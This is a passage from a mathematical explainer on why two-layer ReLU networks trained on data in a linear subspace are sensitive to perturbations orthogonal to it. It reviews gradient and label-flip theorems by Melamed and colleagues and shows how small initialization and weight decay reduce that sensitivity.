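where U is the sum of the squares of ℓ independent standard Gaussian variables. Statisticians call this a chi-squared variable with ℓ degrees of freedom. Its mean is ℓ, so the mean squared length of the off-subspace gradient is kℓ/(md). The k vectors do partly cancel, but only as much as randomly oriented vectors do, and the length of their sum grows like √k.

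It remains to show that U is rarely far below its mean. Laurent and Massart proved in 2000 that, for every t > 0,

Pr[U ≤ ℓ − 2√(ℓt)] ≤ e^(−t).

With t = ℓ/16, the subtracted term is ℓ/2, so U is at most ℓ/2 with probability at most e^(−ℓ/16). Otherwise, the squared length is at least kℓ/(2md), which proves the theorem.

The inequality itself has a short proof. For any s > 0, the probability that ℓ − U is at least a is at most e^(−sa) times the mean of e^(s(ℓ−U)). That mean is a product of ℓ equal factors, one for each squared Gaussian. The logarithm of each factor is

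s − ½ log(1 + 2s),

which is at most s². The probability is therefore at most e^(−sa + ℓs²). Choosing s = a/(2ℓ) makes this e^(−a²/(4ℓ)), and a = ℓ/2 gives e^(−ℓ/16).

### The size of the gradient in numbers

The typical length √(kℓ/(md)) is the square root of the product of k/m, the share of neurons active at x₀, and ℓ/d, the share of dimensions orthogonal to the data. ℓ/d is also the average share of a starting weight vector's squared length that lies outside P. The number of neurons matters only through k/m, because doubling the width while keeping the same share active doubles the number of vectors in the sum but halves the squared length of each.

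In the running example, the typical length is √(0.5 × 752/784) ≈ 0.69 and the guaranteed length is about 0.49. The guarantee fails with probability at most e^(−47), or about 4 × 10⁻²¹. With the same input size and half the neurons active, a larger data subspace gives the following values:

| Dimension of P | ℓ | Typical length | Guaranteed length | Failure probability, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
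| 32 | 752 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 4 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 392 | 392 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 700 | 84 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.005 |
| 719 | 65 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The last row applies to unprocessed MNIST digits, because 65 of their pixels are always black. The gradient shrinks slowly because it depends on the square root of ℓ/d, and it is only 28% shorter than in the running example even when the data fill half of the dimensions. The probability guarantee weakens much faster. With a single off-subspace dimension, the theorem guarantees only a 6% probability that its lower bound holds.

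For large ℓ, the guaranteed length is lower than it needs to be. In the running example, the actual length varies by only about 0.02 around 0.69 from one random start to the next. Setting t = 4.6 in the chi-squared inequality gives a lower bound of 0.64 with probability 99%. The factor of 2 in the theorem lowers the guaranteed length but makes the failure probability extremely small.

A gradient of 0.69 is large compared with what the classification task requires. Suppose two training inputs of opposite classes are 28 apart and the network's outputs at them are 0.3 and −0.3. The average slope along the line between them is then about 0.02, less than a thirtieth of the slope in the steepest off-subspace direction. The slope inside P may be much steeper in places, and the theorem doesn't compare it with the off-subspace slope. It still gives a lower bound on the length of the full gradient,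 because adding the in-subspace part can't reduce that length.

For the high-dimensional case, Melamed and colleagues show in Corollary 4.1 that if ℓ is at least a fixed fraction of d, and k is at least a fixed fraction of m, the off-subspace gradient is longer than some positive constant, with a failure probability that falls exponentially in d. The condition on k is assumed, not proved. About half the neurons are active at a given point before training, but training could leave far fewer active. With a tenth of the neurons active, the typical length in the running example would fall to 0.31. If none were active, both the output and the gradient would be zero.

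### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes nothing about the number of training points, their arrangement within P or their labels. The labels could be random, and training could fail to fit them. The proof also holds for any finite number of training steps. Haldar and colleagues later objected that the vulnerability disappears if training runs to convergence.

The theorem that Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2022 assumes much more. It requires the training points to be nearly orthogonal, which limits their number, and it describes the network after unlimited training. It also gives perturbations only for the training points, whereas the 2023 bound applies throughout P.

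The most demanding assumption in the 2023 theorem is that the data lie exactly in P. If they don't, training changes the off-subspace weights, which also affect which neurons become active. The proof then fails at the independence step, and the theorem gives no estimate of how the gradient changes as the data move away from the subspace.

The proof also relies on the Gaussian starting weights, both for the rotation and for the independence of the two parts of each weight vector. Weights drawn uniformly from an interval, as in one of the experiments by Izmailov and colleagues, lack this rotational symmetry, so the argument would need changes unless the off-subspace directions are individual pixels.

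Fixing the output layer is less important for this result. If training also adjusts the u_i, its steps depend on the neurons' responses to the training inputs, and these responses do not involve the frozen parts. The final u_i are therefore independent of the ŵ_i, and the same calculation gives

√(ℓ · Σ u_i² / (2d)), summed over the active neurons,

as the lower bound. If training enlarges the output weights of the active neurons, the bound increases.

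Finally, the choice of x₀ must not depend on the frozen weights. Under this condition, the bound can cover many points at once. For all 70,000 MNIST images projected onto 32 components, the failure probabilities add up to at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶.

An attacker who knew the frozen weights could instead search P for the point with the smallest gradient. But the gradient depends only on which neurons are active, and a network with 100 neurons has at most about 2 × 10²⁶ combinations of active neurons on a 32-dimensional subspace, ignoring points on the boundaries between regions. Covering all of these combinations requires a failure probability for each one well below 4 × 10⁻²¹. A sharper form of the chi-squared bound lowers it to about 3 × 10⁻³², so for a network this narrow, the lower bound holds almost everywhere in P at once, with a total failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁶. In much wider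 networks there are too many combinations for this calculation, and the constant in the bound would have to be smaller.

### Why a large gradient does not prove that the label flips

If the gradient stayed constant as the input moved, the distance in P^⊥ needed to flip the label would be the output divided by the gradient's length. In the running example, this distance is about 0.43 for an output of 0.3, and about 9.6, roughly a third of the input's length, for an output of log d ≈ 6.7. Melamed and colleagues make the same estimate for large d. At a training point on the margin, the output is at most of order log² d and the gradient's length is at least a constant, so the estimated distance is much smaller than the input's length, √d. They call this estimate rough and informal, since the label may not flip at all.

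The proof of Theorem 4.1 uses the size of the output weights but not their signs, so the bound also holds if every u_i is +1/√m. In that case, no perturbation can make the output negative, as with the single neuron described earlier. A proof that the label flips must therefore use the neurons with negative output weights, or some other fact that the gradient bound doesn't contain.

One sufficient condition is that the gradient changes little between x₀ and the point where the output should cross zero. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, expressed this through the inequality

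|f(x + z) − f(x) − ⟨z, ∇f(x)⟩| ≤ ‖z‖ · D,

where D is the largest change in the gradient within distance ‖z‖ of x. If D is much smaller than the gradient at x, a perturbation only slightly longer than |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ is enough to change the sign. They proved that random ReLU networks of constant depth satisfy the condition if no layer is too narrow.

The 2023 independence argument cannot establish this condition in a trained network, because it applies only at points of P. At x₀ + z, the input to neuron i includes the extra term ⟨ŵ_i, z⟩, so the set of active neurons depends on the frozen parts. If an attacker follows the gradient to choose z, then z depends on them too.

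Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, supplied the missing step for a smooth activation function. Their main subject is an attack that chooses which wrong class to aim for by dividing differences in output by differences in gradient, so they needed to know whether the gradient at the original image remains informative further away. They kept the same subspace, starting weights and fixed output layer, but replaced the ReLU with a function whose slope is never below some s > 0 and changes at a rate of at most L. A smoothed leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, is an example. With probability at least 1 − δ, the off-subspace gradient changes by at most

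20LR · (√(log(m/δ)/ℓ) + log(1/δ)/m)

when the input moves a distance of up to R orthogonally to P. This holds for all such movements from all points of P at once, so it covers perturbations chosen with knowledge of the frozen weights.

They also give a lower bound on the gradient itself, of s√(1 − 2√(log(1/δ)/d)). This cannot be right when ℓ is much smaller than d, because even a network with constant slope s has a typical off-subspace gradient of only s√(ℓ/d). The chi-squared inequality gives a corrected bound of

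s · √(ℓ/d) · √(1 − 2√(log(1/δ)/ℓ)).

The correction does not affect their conclusion, which assumes that ℓ is at least a fixed fraction of d. If the network also has at least on the order of ℓ neurons, the gradient changes negligibly over distances much smaller than √ℓ, up to a logarithmic factor. If a point's output is small enough, a perturbation in P^⊥ of about the size given by the quotient then changes its label.

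This result concerns very high dimensions. With 10,000 neurons, L = 1, δ = 0.01 and a perturbation of length 1, the bound on the change in the running example is about 2.7, while the gradient itself has length at most about 1 if the slopes do not exceed 1. ReLU also violates both conditions on the activation function, since its slope is zero for negative inputs and jumps at zero. For ReLU networks, Melamed and colleagues had to choose a perturbation whose effect they could control neuron by neuron.

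## 2023: one direction that flips the prediction at any point of the subspace

To prove that labels flip, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) chose a perturbation that doesn't follow the input gradient. It combines the frozen weights of every neuron, including those that are inactive at the input. With ŵ_i again standing for the frozen part of w_i, let

V = Σ sign(u_i) ŵ_i, summed over all m neurons.

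Theorem 5.1 shows that in a sufficiently narrow network, moving any input in the subspace P far enough along V or −V changes its predicted label. V is the same for every input, but the distance needed varies.

### The theorem

Take a point x₀ of P with a nonzero output, and let y₀ be its predicted label. A neuron supports the prediction if its output weight has the same sign as y₀, and opposes it otherwise. Let k′ be the number of opposing neurons that are active at x₀. The theorem needs at least one of them, and it also needs

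ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d).

The perturbation is

z = −y₀ α V, where α = 8√m · d · |N(x₀)| / (ℓk′).

With probability at least 1 − 5(m e^(−ℓ/16) + 1/√d) over the starting weights, N(x₀ + z) and N(x₀) have opposite signs, and

‖z‖ ≤ 8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ).

(The paper prints N(x₀) without the absolute value. For a negative output, that would reverse z and push the output further from zero.)

In the high-dimensional case, Corollary 5.1 shows that ‖z‖ is at most a constant times |N(x₀)| if ℓ is at least a fixed fraction of d and k′ is at least a fixed fraction of m. The assumption about k′ is stronger than the gradient theorem's, where all active neurons count. If only supporting neurons were active at x₀, the gradient could still be large, but k′ would be zero and the flip theorem would not apply.

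### Each neuron's own term and the cross terms

Suppose the prediction is +1, so that z = −αV and the opposing neurons are those with negative output weights. Because z is orthogonal to P, it changes the input of neuron i by

⟨ŵ_i, z⟩ = −α sign(u_i) ‖ŵ_i‖² − α ⟨ŵ_i, Σ sign(u_j) ŵ_j⟩, with the sum over j ≠ i.

The first term comes from the neuron's own frozen weights and always has the desired sign. It lowers the input of a supporting neuron and raises the input of an opposing one. The cross term comes from the other m − 1 neurons and can have either sign.

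The frozen weights keep their Gaussian initial values, so the sizes of both terms are easy to calculate. The squared length ‖ŵ_i‖² is about ℓ/d. The cross term is the inner product of two independent Gaussian vectors, and apart from the factor α its standard deviation is √(ℓ(m − 1))/d. The own term is therefore larger by a factor of about √(ℓ/(m − 1)). The width condition contains a logarithm because the proof requires the own term to be larger for all m neurons at once.

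Melamed and colleagues bound the two terms separately. By the chi-squared inequality, the own term is at least αℓ/(2d), except with probability e^(−ℓ/16). The cross term is at most

(α/d) · √(2ℓ(m − 1) log(m²d)),

except with probability e^(−ℓ/16) + 2/(m√d). The width condition makes this at most αℓ/(4d), half of the guaranteed own term. So every opposing neuron's input rises by at least αℓ/(4d), and every supporting neuron's input falls by at least that much. If the constant in the condition were 8 instead of 32, every input would still move in the right direction, but the proof would have no lower bound on how far.

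The effect on the output follows from the shape of the ReLU:

- Lowering the input of a supporting neuron can't increase its contribution, whether or not the neuron switches off.
- Raising the input of an inactive opposing neuron either has no effect or switches the neuron on, which lowers the output.
- An active opposing neuron is already above its threshold, so it passes on the whole increase and lowers the output by at least αℓ/(4d√m).

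The proof counts only the k′ active opposing neurons, which together lower the output by at least k′αℓ/(4d√m). This bound equals 2N(x₀) for the chosen α, so the new output is at most −N(x₀).

The length of z is α‖V‖. Since V is a sum of m independent Gaussian vectors, ‖V‖² has mean mℓ/d, and it exceeds twice that value with probability at most e^(−ℓ/16). Multiplying the resulting bound on ‖V‖ by α gives the bound in the theorem.

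In the two-neuron running example, if the supporting neuron's input at x₀ is 1.2 and the opposing neuron's is 0.4, the output is (1.2 − 0.4)/√2 ≈ 0.57. The neurons' frozen parts are nearly orthogonal, so we can ignore the cross terms. Moving along −V lowers the larger input and raises the smaller one at the same rate. After a perturbation of length about 0.58, both inputs are 0.8 and the output is zero. The theorem's z has length about 9.2, much longer than needed to flip the prediction. It switches off the supporting neuron, raises the opposing neuron's input to 6.8 and takes the output to about −4.8.

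### Why the proof does not follow the gradient

The input gradient at x₀ contains the frozen weights of the active neurons only. If z followed the gradient, the change in an active neuron's input would include a term from its own weights. The change in an inactive neuron's input would contain only cross terms, so that input would be about as likely to rise as to fall. A supporting neuron just below its threshold could then switch on and push the output back up. Melamed and colleagues could not rule this out, because training determines how many inactive neurons lie near their thresholds. Including all the neurons in V adds a term from each inactive supporting neuron's own weights, which pushes that neuron further below its threshold.

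This choice makes the perturbation somewhat longer. The cosine of the angle between V and the off-subspace gradient is about √(k/m), so the angle is 45 degrees when half the neurons are active. The output initially changes along V at a rate of about

(k/m) · √(ℓ/d),

compared with √(kℓ/(md)) along the gradient. In the running example, the rates are 0.49 and 0.69. Dividing the output by them gives first-order estimates of the flip distance: 2.0·|N(x₀)| along V and 1.4·|N(x₀)| along the gradient. At an output of 0.3, these are about 0.61 and 0.43. Both estimates assume that the gradient stays roughly constant along the way, which the theorem does not prove.

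An attacker would therefore normally prefer the gradient. V is useful for the proof because its effect on each neuron is predictable.

### One draw of the weights for all inputs

The proof requires the random starting weights to satisfy conditions on the lengths of the frozen vectors, their cross terms and the length of V. These conditions don't depend on x₀, so if they hold, the conclusion holds at every point of P that has an active opposing neuron, including points that an attacker chooses after examining the weights. The lower bound on the gradient needed a separate calculation to cover many points, because its random sum changes with the set of active neurons.

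The point x₀ affects only the sign and length of z, through the output N(x₀) and k′. An attacker could add one fixed multiple of −V to many inputs and flip every positive prediction for which |N(x₀)|·m/k′ is small enough. Flipping negative predictions requires a multiple of V instead, because adding the first vector never raises the output.

In the theorem's setting, V is also determined before training. It depends on the starting weights, the signs of the output weights and the subspace, but not on the labels or the arrangement of the examples in P. If we retrained the network from the same starting weights with every label reversed, moving inputs along the same line would still flip its predictions.

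The argument also works when the output layer is trained. As with the gradient bound, the final output weights are independent of the frozen weights, so we can build V from the signs of the final output weights and replace k′/√m by the sum of |u_i| over the active opposing neurons. The line is still the same for all inputs, but we may no longer be able to compute it before training.

### The constants at ordinary sizes

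In the running example, where ℓ = 752, the width condition allows at most three neurons, since three require ℓ ≥ 567 and four require ℓ ≥ 906. The bound on the failure probability is 5/28, or about 0.18, and almost all of it comes from the 1/√d term. The bound is larger than necessary because the proof counts all m neurons twice, once in the supporting group and once in the opposing group. Counting each neuron once reduces the bound to about 0.07.

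The length bound is also weak. With three neurons, one of them active and opposing, the bound is about 35·|N(x₀)|. This exceeds the input length of 28 once the output's magnitude reaches about 0.8, and an untrained network's output already has a magnitude of about 0.7.

The condition allows only modest widths even in much higher dimensions. A network with 100 neurons needs about 64,000 off-subspace dimensions to meet it. The limit is about 200 neurons for colour images with 150,528 values, the ImageNet size used in the dimpled manifold experiments. The theorem is best read as an asymptotic result, because it shows how the flip distance scales but gives no useful guarantee at the size of MNIST.

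The first-order estimate indicates how much of the length bound comes from the proof technique. Suppose half the neurons are active, and half of those oppose the prediction. The theorem's bound is then about 46·|N(x₀)| in the running example, 23 times the estimate along V. Four steps in the proof account for the whole factor:

| Step in the proof | Factor |
|---|---|
| Uses a quarter of the typical own term as the change in each neuron's input | 4 |
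| Takes the output to −N(x₀), when reaching zero would do | 2 |
| Ignores the active supporting neurons, whose inputs fall | 2 |
| Allows ‖V‖² to be twice its mean | √2 |

The width limit is also conservative. With 50 neurons in the running example, the own term is about 3.9 times the cross term's standard deviation, and the chance that at least one neuron moves in the wrong direction is about 0.2%. With 100 neurons, it is roughly a quarter. So the sign pattern that the proof relies on typically holds at widths well above three, though not at the widths common in practice.

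### Wider networks

With 4,000 neurons in the running example, the cross terms are typically 2.3 times as large as the own terms, and about a third of the neurons move in the wrong direction. The network's output may still change as intended because, summed over many neurons, the cross terms largely cancel while the own terms add up. To first order, the rate at which the output changes along V varies by about 5% from one random start to the next, regardless of the width.

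Neurons near their thresholds can disrupt this cancellation. If a supporting neuron's input is exactly zero, moving it down leaves the neuron's output at zero, but moving it up increases the output. With 4,000 neurons, its output would rise on average by about half the typical own term, even though its own term pushes its input down. Opposing neurons at their thresholds have the reverse effect on the network's output. The disruption becomes a problem if training leaves many more supporting than opposing neurons near their thresholds at x₀. Such an imbalance is unlikely before training, because neuron inputs have standard deviation 1 and the perturbation changes them by much less. The 2023 assumptions allow almost any arrangement of the data and labels in P, so they barely constrain where the neurons end up.

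Melamed and colleagues met the same obstacle in their 2024 analysis of smooth activation functions. They explain that proofs for random ReLU networks bound the number of neurons that change sign, but training makes the weights, and therefore this number, depend on the data. They suggest extending the analysis to ReLU by assuming either Gaussian data or far more neurons than training examples. Their theorem needs at least on the order of ℓ neurons, while the 2023 theorem requires many fewer. Neither theorem covers a trained ReLU network with thousands of neurons on MNIST-sized inputs.

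Haldar and colleagues summarise the 2023 bound as |N(x₀)|·√(d/ℓ), up to constants. This omits the factor m/k′, so it is accurate only if a fixed share of the neurons are active and opposing. They attribute the differences between their results and those of 2023 to the linear subspace, the initialization and "lazy training", but do not list the width condition. Lazy training usually means the weights stay close to their starting values. The proof of Theorem 5.1 needs this only for the frozen part of the weights, and the part inside P can move any distance.

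### Small compared with what

Corollary 5.1 compares the perturbation with the output, but whether a perturbation is small depends on the size of the input. Melamed and colleagues consider inputs with coordinates of order 1, whose length is of order √d, so they need the output to grow more slowly than √d.

By the paper's Remark 3.1, the estimate of the margin given at the start, the outputs at training points on the margin are at most of order log² d after a number of steps polynomial in d. At an output of log² d, the derivative of the loss is below d^(−log d), or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ at d = 784. With 60,000 examples, 100 neurons and a step size of 0.1, a billion further steps would move each weight vector by less than a millionth. Given the bound on the outputs, ‖z‖/‖x₀‖ for points on the margin is at most of order log² d/√d, which tends to zero as d grows.

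The estimate requires a limit on the number of steps because the margin can keep growing if training continues indefinitely. It also applies only to correctly classified training points with the smallest output, which are the points on the margin. These may be common. Melamed and colleagues cite an experiment by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir in which over 90% of training points drawn from a sphere were on the margin, and other work that found a large portion of CIFAR-10 on the margin. The remark gives no upper bound on the output for other training points or for test points, so flipping their predictions may require a longer perturbation.

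The ratio log² d/√d becomes small only in very high dimensions. The table gives the perturbation length as a multiple of the input length √d, assuming that ℓ is close to d, half the neurons are active and half of those oppose the prediction:

| d | Estimate along V, output log d | Estimate along V, output log² d | Theorem's bound, output log d | Theorem's bound, output log² d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
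| 784 | 0.48 | 3.2 | 11 | 72 |
| 150,528 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 1.4 | 17 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.61 |

The theorem's bound falls below the input length only when the dimension d reaches about 300 million if the network's outputs are log² d, or about 330,000 if they are log d. Outputs of log d already reduce the loss derivative to about 1/d.

In practice, training may stop much earlier. At a margin of 0.3 in the running example, the perturbation along V has an estimated length of 0.61, about 2% of the input's length. That is small by most standards, but it is only a first-order estimate.

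The length of an off-subspace perturbation can also be compared with the distance between the classes. If two training inputs of opposite classes are 28 apart, an off-subspace perturbation of length 0.61 is tiny compared with the distance between them. If they are only 0.5 apart, some perturbation inside P of length at most 0.25 must take one of them to the decision boundary, so the network is not clearly more sensitive to off-subspace perturbations. The theorem assumes nothing about this distance, so it cannot show that off-subspace perturbations are shorter than those inside P.

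The comparison with the input's length also depends on how the data are scaled. Suppose we divide all inputs by 28, so that they have length 1, and again train to a margin of 0.3 from the standard starting weights. The frozen weights keep the same size, and with half the neurons active the gradient is still about 0.69. The estimated flip distances are still 0.61 along V and 0.43 along the gradient, but these are now 61% and 43% of the input's length. If the output were log d instead of 0.3, the perturbation along V would be almost 14 times as long as the input.

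Dividing the inputs by 28 has the same effect on the output as dividing the first-layer weights by 28, because ⟨w_i, x/28⟩ = ⟨w_i/28, x⟩. Training on inputs of length 1 is therefore equivalent to training on inputs of length 28 with starting weights 28 times smaller and a step size 784 times smaller.

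## 2023: proofs that small initialization and weight decay reduce the sensitivity

The rescaling argument shows that the size of the starting weights matters relative to the length of the inputs, so whoever trains the network can choose how sensitive it will be off the subspace. Melamed and colleagues analysed two ways to shrink the frozen weights: drawing smaller weights at the start, and using weight decay, which keeps shrinking them during training.

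### Smaller starting weights

Suppose each first-layer weight starts as a Gaussian with standard deviation β instead of the standard 1/√d, and everything else stays the same. Let x₀ be a point of P at which k of the m neurons are active after training. Theorem 6.1 is an upper bound on the off-subspace gradient:

‖Π ∂N(x₀)/∂x‖ ≤ β√(2kℓ/m),

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16).

The proof reuses most of the argument for the lower bound. The projected gradient is still a sum of k independent Gaussian vectors, and each coordinate of the sum has variance β²k/m. Its squared length is therefore (β²k/m)·U, where U is a chi-squared variable with ℓ degrees of freedom. This time U must not be far above its mean. Laurent and Massart also proved that

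Pr[U ≥ ℓ + 2√(ℓt) + 2t] ≤ e^(−t).

With t = ℓ/16, the threshold is ℓ + ℓ/2 + ℓ/8 = 1.625ℓ. So U exceeds 2ℓ with probability at most e^(−ℓ/16), and the theorem follows. (The printed proof cites the lemma for the lower tail at this step, but the paper also proves the one it needs.)

For general β, the lower bound from Theorem 4.1 becomes β√(kℓ/(2m)), half the upper bound. The off-subspace gradient is therefore proportional to β, up to a factor of 2. In the running example with the standard initialization, the bounds are 0.49 and 0.98.

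Corollary 6.1 sets β = 1/(d√2). Since k is at most m and ℓ is at most d, the gradient's length is then at most β√(2d) = 1/√d. At d = 784, this reduces the standard deviation from 1/28 to about 1/1,109, a factor of √(2d) ≈ 40. The typical gradient in the running example falls from 0.69 to about 0.017. For an output of 0.3, the estimated perturbation length (the output divided by the gradient's length) rises from 0.43 to about 17, more than half the input's length. If the output is at least some constant, the same estimate gives a perturbation of length at least of order √d, the same order as the input's length.

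A smaller initialization changes how the in-subspace weights develop, so it may also change how many neurons end up active. The corollary allows for this by assuming the worst case, k = m.

### Weight decay

Weight decay adds ½λ‖w‖² to the loss, where w stands for all the first-layer weights together. As in He and colleagues' lemma, the penalty alone acts on the frozen weights. Because of the ½, each step of size η multiplies them by 1 − ηλ instead of 1 − 2ηλ, so T steps multiply them by (1 − ηλ)^T. Theorem 6.2 inserts this factor into the previous bound for the standard start:

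‖Π ∂N(x₀)/∂x‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)^T · √(2kℓ/(md)),

again with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16).

The independence step still works, because ‖w_i‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of the in-subspace and orthogonal parts of w_i. The penalty therefore acts on each part separately, and the in-subspace weights evolve independently of the orthogonal ones.

By Corollary 6.2, the gradient is at most 1/√d once (1 − ηλ)^T is at most 1/√(2d). This takes about

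T = log(2d) / (2ηλ)

steps. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005, which are the values in one of their small demonstrations, and d = 784, T is about 37,000. For the 60,000 MNIST training images in batches of 64, that is 39 epochs. The dimension matters little because it enters through a logarithm, and inputs with 150,528 values need about 63,000 steps. If the step size falls during training, the decay slows down with it.

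Melamed and colleagues describe weight decay as equivalent to using a smaller initialization and training without a penalty. This is true only of the frozen weights, those orthogonal to the data subspace. The penalty also pulls the in-subspace weights toward zero, which makes the network's outputs smaller in magnitude, so a smaller perturbation can flip their sign.

A small example shows how much. Suppose the only training inputs are x and −x, both of length 28, with opposite labels. Training turns the neurons with positive output weights towards x and the others towards −x, until the loss and the penalty balance. The output at x then has a size q that satisfies

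q(1 + e^q) = 392/λ.

For λ = 0.005, q is about 9.1, falling to about 4.6 for λ = 0.8 and about 1 for λ = 100. The output settles at a positive value while the frozen weights keep decaying towards zero, so in this example the flip distance off the subspace grows without limit. The same penalty gives smaller outputs when the classes lie closer together.

### A lower bound on the flip distance

Theorems 6.1 and 6.2 bound the gradient only at a single point, x₀. They don't rule out a small perturbation that flips the sign of the network's output, because neurons that are inactive at x₀ may become active nearby. Melamed and colleagues did not derive a lower bound on the size of a perturbation that flips the sign, but one follows from the freezing lemma by a short proof.

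Let Ŵ be the m × ℓ matrix whose rows are the frozen weights. An off-subspace step z changes the input of neuron i by ⟨ŵ_i, z⟩. The ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, meaning its output never changes by more than its input does, and each output weight has size 1/√m. Therefore

|N(x₀ + z) − N(x₀)| ≤ (1/√m) · Σ |⟨ŵ_i, z⟩| ≤ ‖Ŵz‖ ≤ ‖Ŵ‖ · ‖z‖.

The middle inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and ‖Ŵ‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A theorem of Gordon, which *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (2010) quotes, bounds the mean spectral norm of an m × ℓ matrix of independent standard Gaussians by √m + √ℓ. So ‖Ŵ‖ is at most about β(√m + √ℓ). The label can't flip until the output has changed by |N(x₀)|, which requires

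‖z‖ ≥ |N(x₀)| / (β(√m + √ℓ)), approximately.

With 100 neurons in the running example, β(√m + √ℓ) is (10 + 27.4)/28 ≈ 1.34, so no off-subspace step shorter than about 0.75·|N(x₀)| flips the label. Because the spectral norm rarely exceeds its mean by much, a slightly weaker bound of 0.68·|N(x₀)| fails with probability below 0.04%. Both bounds are about half the first-order estimate of the step needed along the gradient, 1.4·|N(x₀)|.

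For a given output, dividing β by c multiplies the guaranteed distance by c. At the scale of Corollary 6.1, that distance is about 30·|N(x₀)|, or 8.9 for an output of 0.3. With weight decay, (1 − ηλ)^T/√d replaces β, and |N(x₀)| is the output after the penalty has lowered it.

The guarantee depends only on Ŵ, so it holds for all points of P and all off-subspace steps at once, including steps that an attacker chooses after reading the weights. Biases do not affect it. If training also changes the output layer, ‖Ŵ‖ must be multiplied by the length of the output weight vector, which is 1 in the theorems' setting.

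The guaranteed distance shrinks as the network gets wider, because the Cauchy–Schwarz step allows for every neuron pushing the output in the same direction. With 4,000 neurons, it falls to 0.31·|N(x₀)|. The typical gradient doesn't depend on the width, so the true distance probably falls much less.

In narrow networks, the actual flip distance must also grow as β shrinks. Replacing 1/d with β² throughout the proof of Theorem 5.1 gives a flipping perturbation of length at most

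8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) / (β√ℓ),

where k′ is again the number of active opposing neurons. Both this bound and the guarantee are proportional to 1/β.

### Demonstrations on a line and a plane

Melamed and colleagues first tested both remedies on data small enough to plot. They trained each network three times: with an ordinary start, with a smaller start, and with an ordinary start plus weight decay. These were the settings:

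| | Line, two-layer network | Raised plane, two-layer network | Plane through the origin, two-layer network | Line, five-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training points | 7 | 25 | 25 | 7 |
| Input dimensions | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Neurons per hidden layer | 100 | 4,000 | 400 | 100 |
| Smaller start: weights divided by | 3 | 3.5 (first layer only) | 3 | 3 |
| Weight decay λ | 0.005 | 0.8 (first layer only) | 0.005 | 0.01 |
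| Step size, ordinary start | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Step size, smaller start | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Step size, weight decay | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Margin at which training stopped | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

After ordinary training, the decision boundary passed close to the data points in the off-subspace direction. Small initialization and weight decay each moved it much further away. For the plane through the origin and the five-layer network, the boundary became almost perpendicular to the data, so moving a point straight off the data would hardly bring it closer to the boundary. The effect was smaller for the raised plane, where Melamed and colleagues had chosen the starting weights to keep the effect small enough to plot clearly.

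Unlike the networks in the theorems, these have biases, and training adjusts every layer. Three of the four use the default starting weights of the software library PyTorch, which are uniform instead of Gaussian. The raised plane lies at height 0.5, so by the offset argument the vertical weights of the network trained on it are not frozen. The remedies worked despite these differences, but the demonstrations have too few dimensions to confirm how the effect depends on ℓ or d.

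In three of the four demonstrations, the run with the smaller initialization used steps two to ten times as large as the ordinary run's. This doesn't favour the smaller initialization off the subspace, since gradient steps of any size leave the frozen weights unchanged. The weight-decay runs are harder to interpret because Melamed and colleagues stopped at a fixed margin and do not give the number of steps. In the demonstration with data on a line and a two-layer network, weight decay needs about 11,000 steps to shrink the frozen weights threefold, so it is unclear how far they had decayed when training stopped.

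When training adjusts the later layers, only the reduction from shrinking the first layer's initial weights lasts. In the two-layer linear example from He and colleagues' equations, the off-subspace coefficient after training was 0.27. Dividing both layers' initial weights by 3 makes the coefficient nine times smaller before training but only three times smaller after it, at about 0.089, because the output layer's weights have to grow back to fit the data. The same probably happens in the five-layer network, where dividing every layer's initial weights by 3 reduces the initial output by a factor of 243 if biases have no effect.

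### Attacks on and off the subspace

A larger experiment used 784 input dimensions and a three-layer network. Melamed and colleagues divided the first layer's initial weights by a range of factors and kept those of the later layers at their standard scale. They trained the network on random points on a 28-dimensional sphere and, separately, on MNIST images projected onto 32 principal components. Both data sets satisfy the subspace assumption exactly.

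After training, they attacked 200 randomly chosen points with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps along the input gradient and keeps the result within set limits. They ran the attack three times, with the perturbation confined to the data subspace, confined to the orthogonal directions, and unrestricted. As the first-layer weights got smaller, the orthogonal and unrestricted attacks needed longer perturbations. The length needed within the data subspace barely changed.

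These measurements alone would not prove that the networks had become more robust, because an attack can miss the shortest perturbation, but the flip-distance guarantee supports the measurements. The guarantee extends to a three-layer network if one divides it by the spectral norms of the later layers, although training can increase those norms and weaken the guarantee.

The result for attacks within the subspace limits what the remedy can achieve. An unrestricted attacker can always choose a perturbation inside P, so the unrestricted flip distance cannot exceed the in-subspace one. Shamir and colleagues' measurements suggest that if a remedy removed all off-manifold sensitivity and left the on-manifold distance unchanged, the average unrestricted distance could rise at most 3.6-fold on MNIST and about sixfold on CIFAR-10.

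Melamed and colleagues did not test small initialization or weight decay on unprocessed images, where training leaves few weights exactly unchanged. Smaller initialization can't prevent training from changing the other weights. Weight decay can counter those changes, but the gradient of the loss works against it. Researchers later found that neither remedy helps much on clustered data.

### Initialization and robustness without the subspace assumption

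Other researchers have linked large starting weights to fragility without assuming that the data lie in a subspace. In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) analysed wide two-layer networks that learn a quadratic function from unlimited samples. They found that lazy training can worsen robustness because the random starting weights have the wrong scale. They also found that in some regimes robustness can only get worse as the test error falls, even with smaller starting weights.

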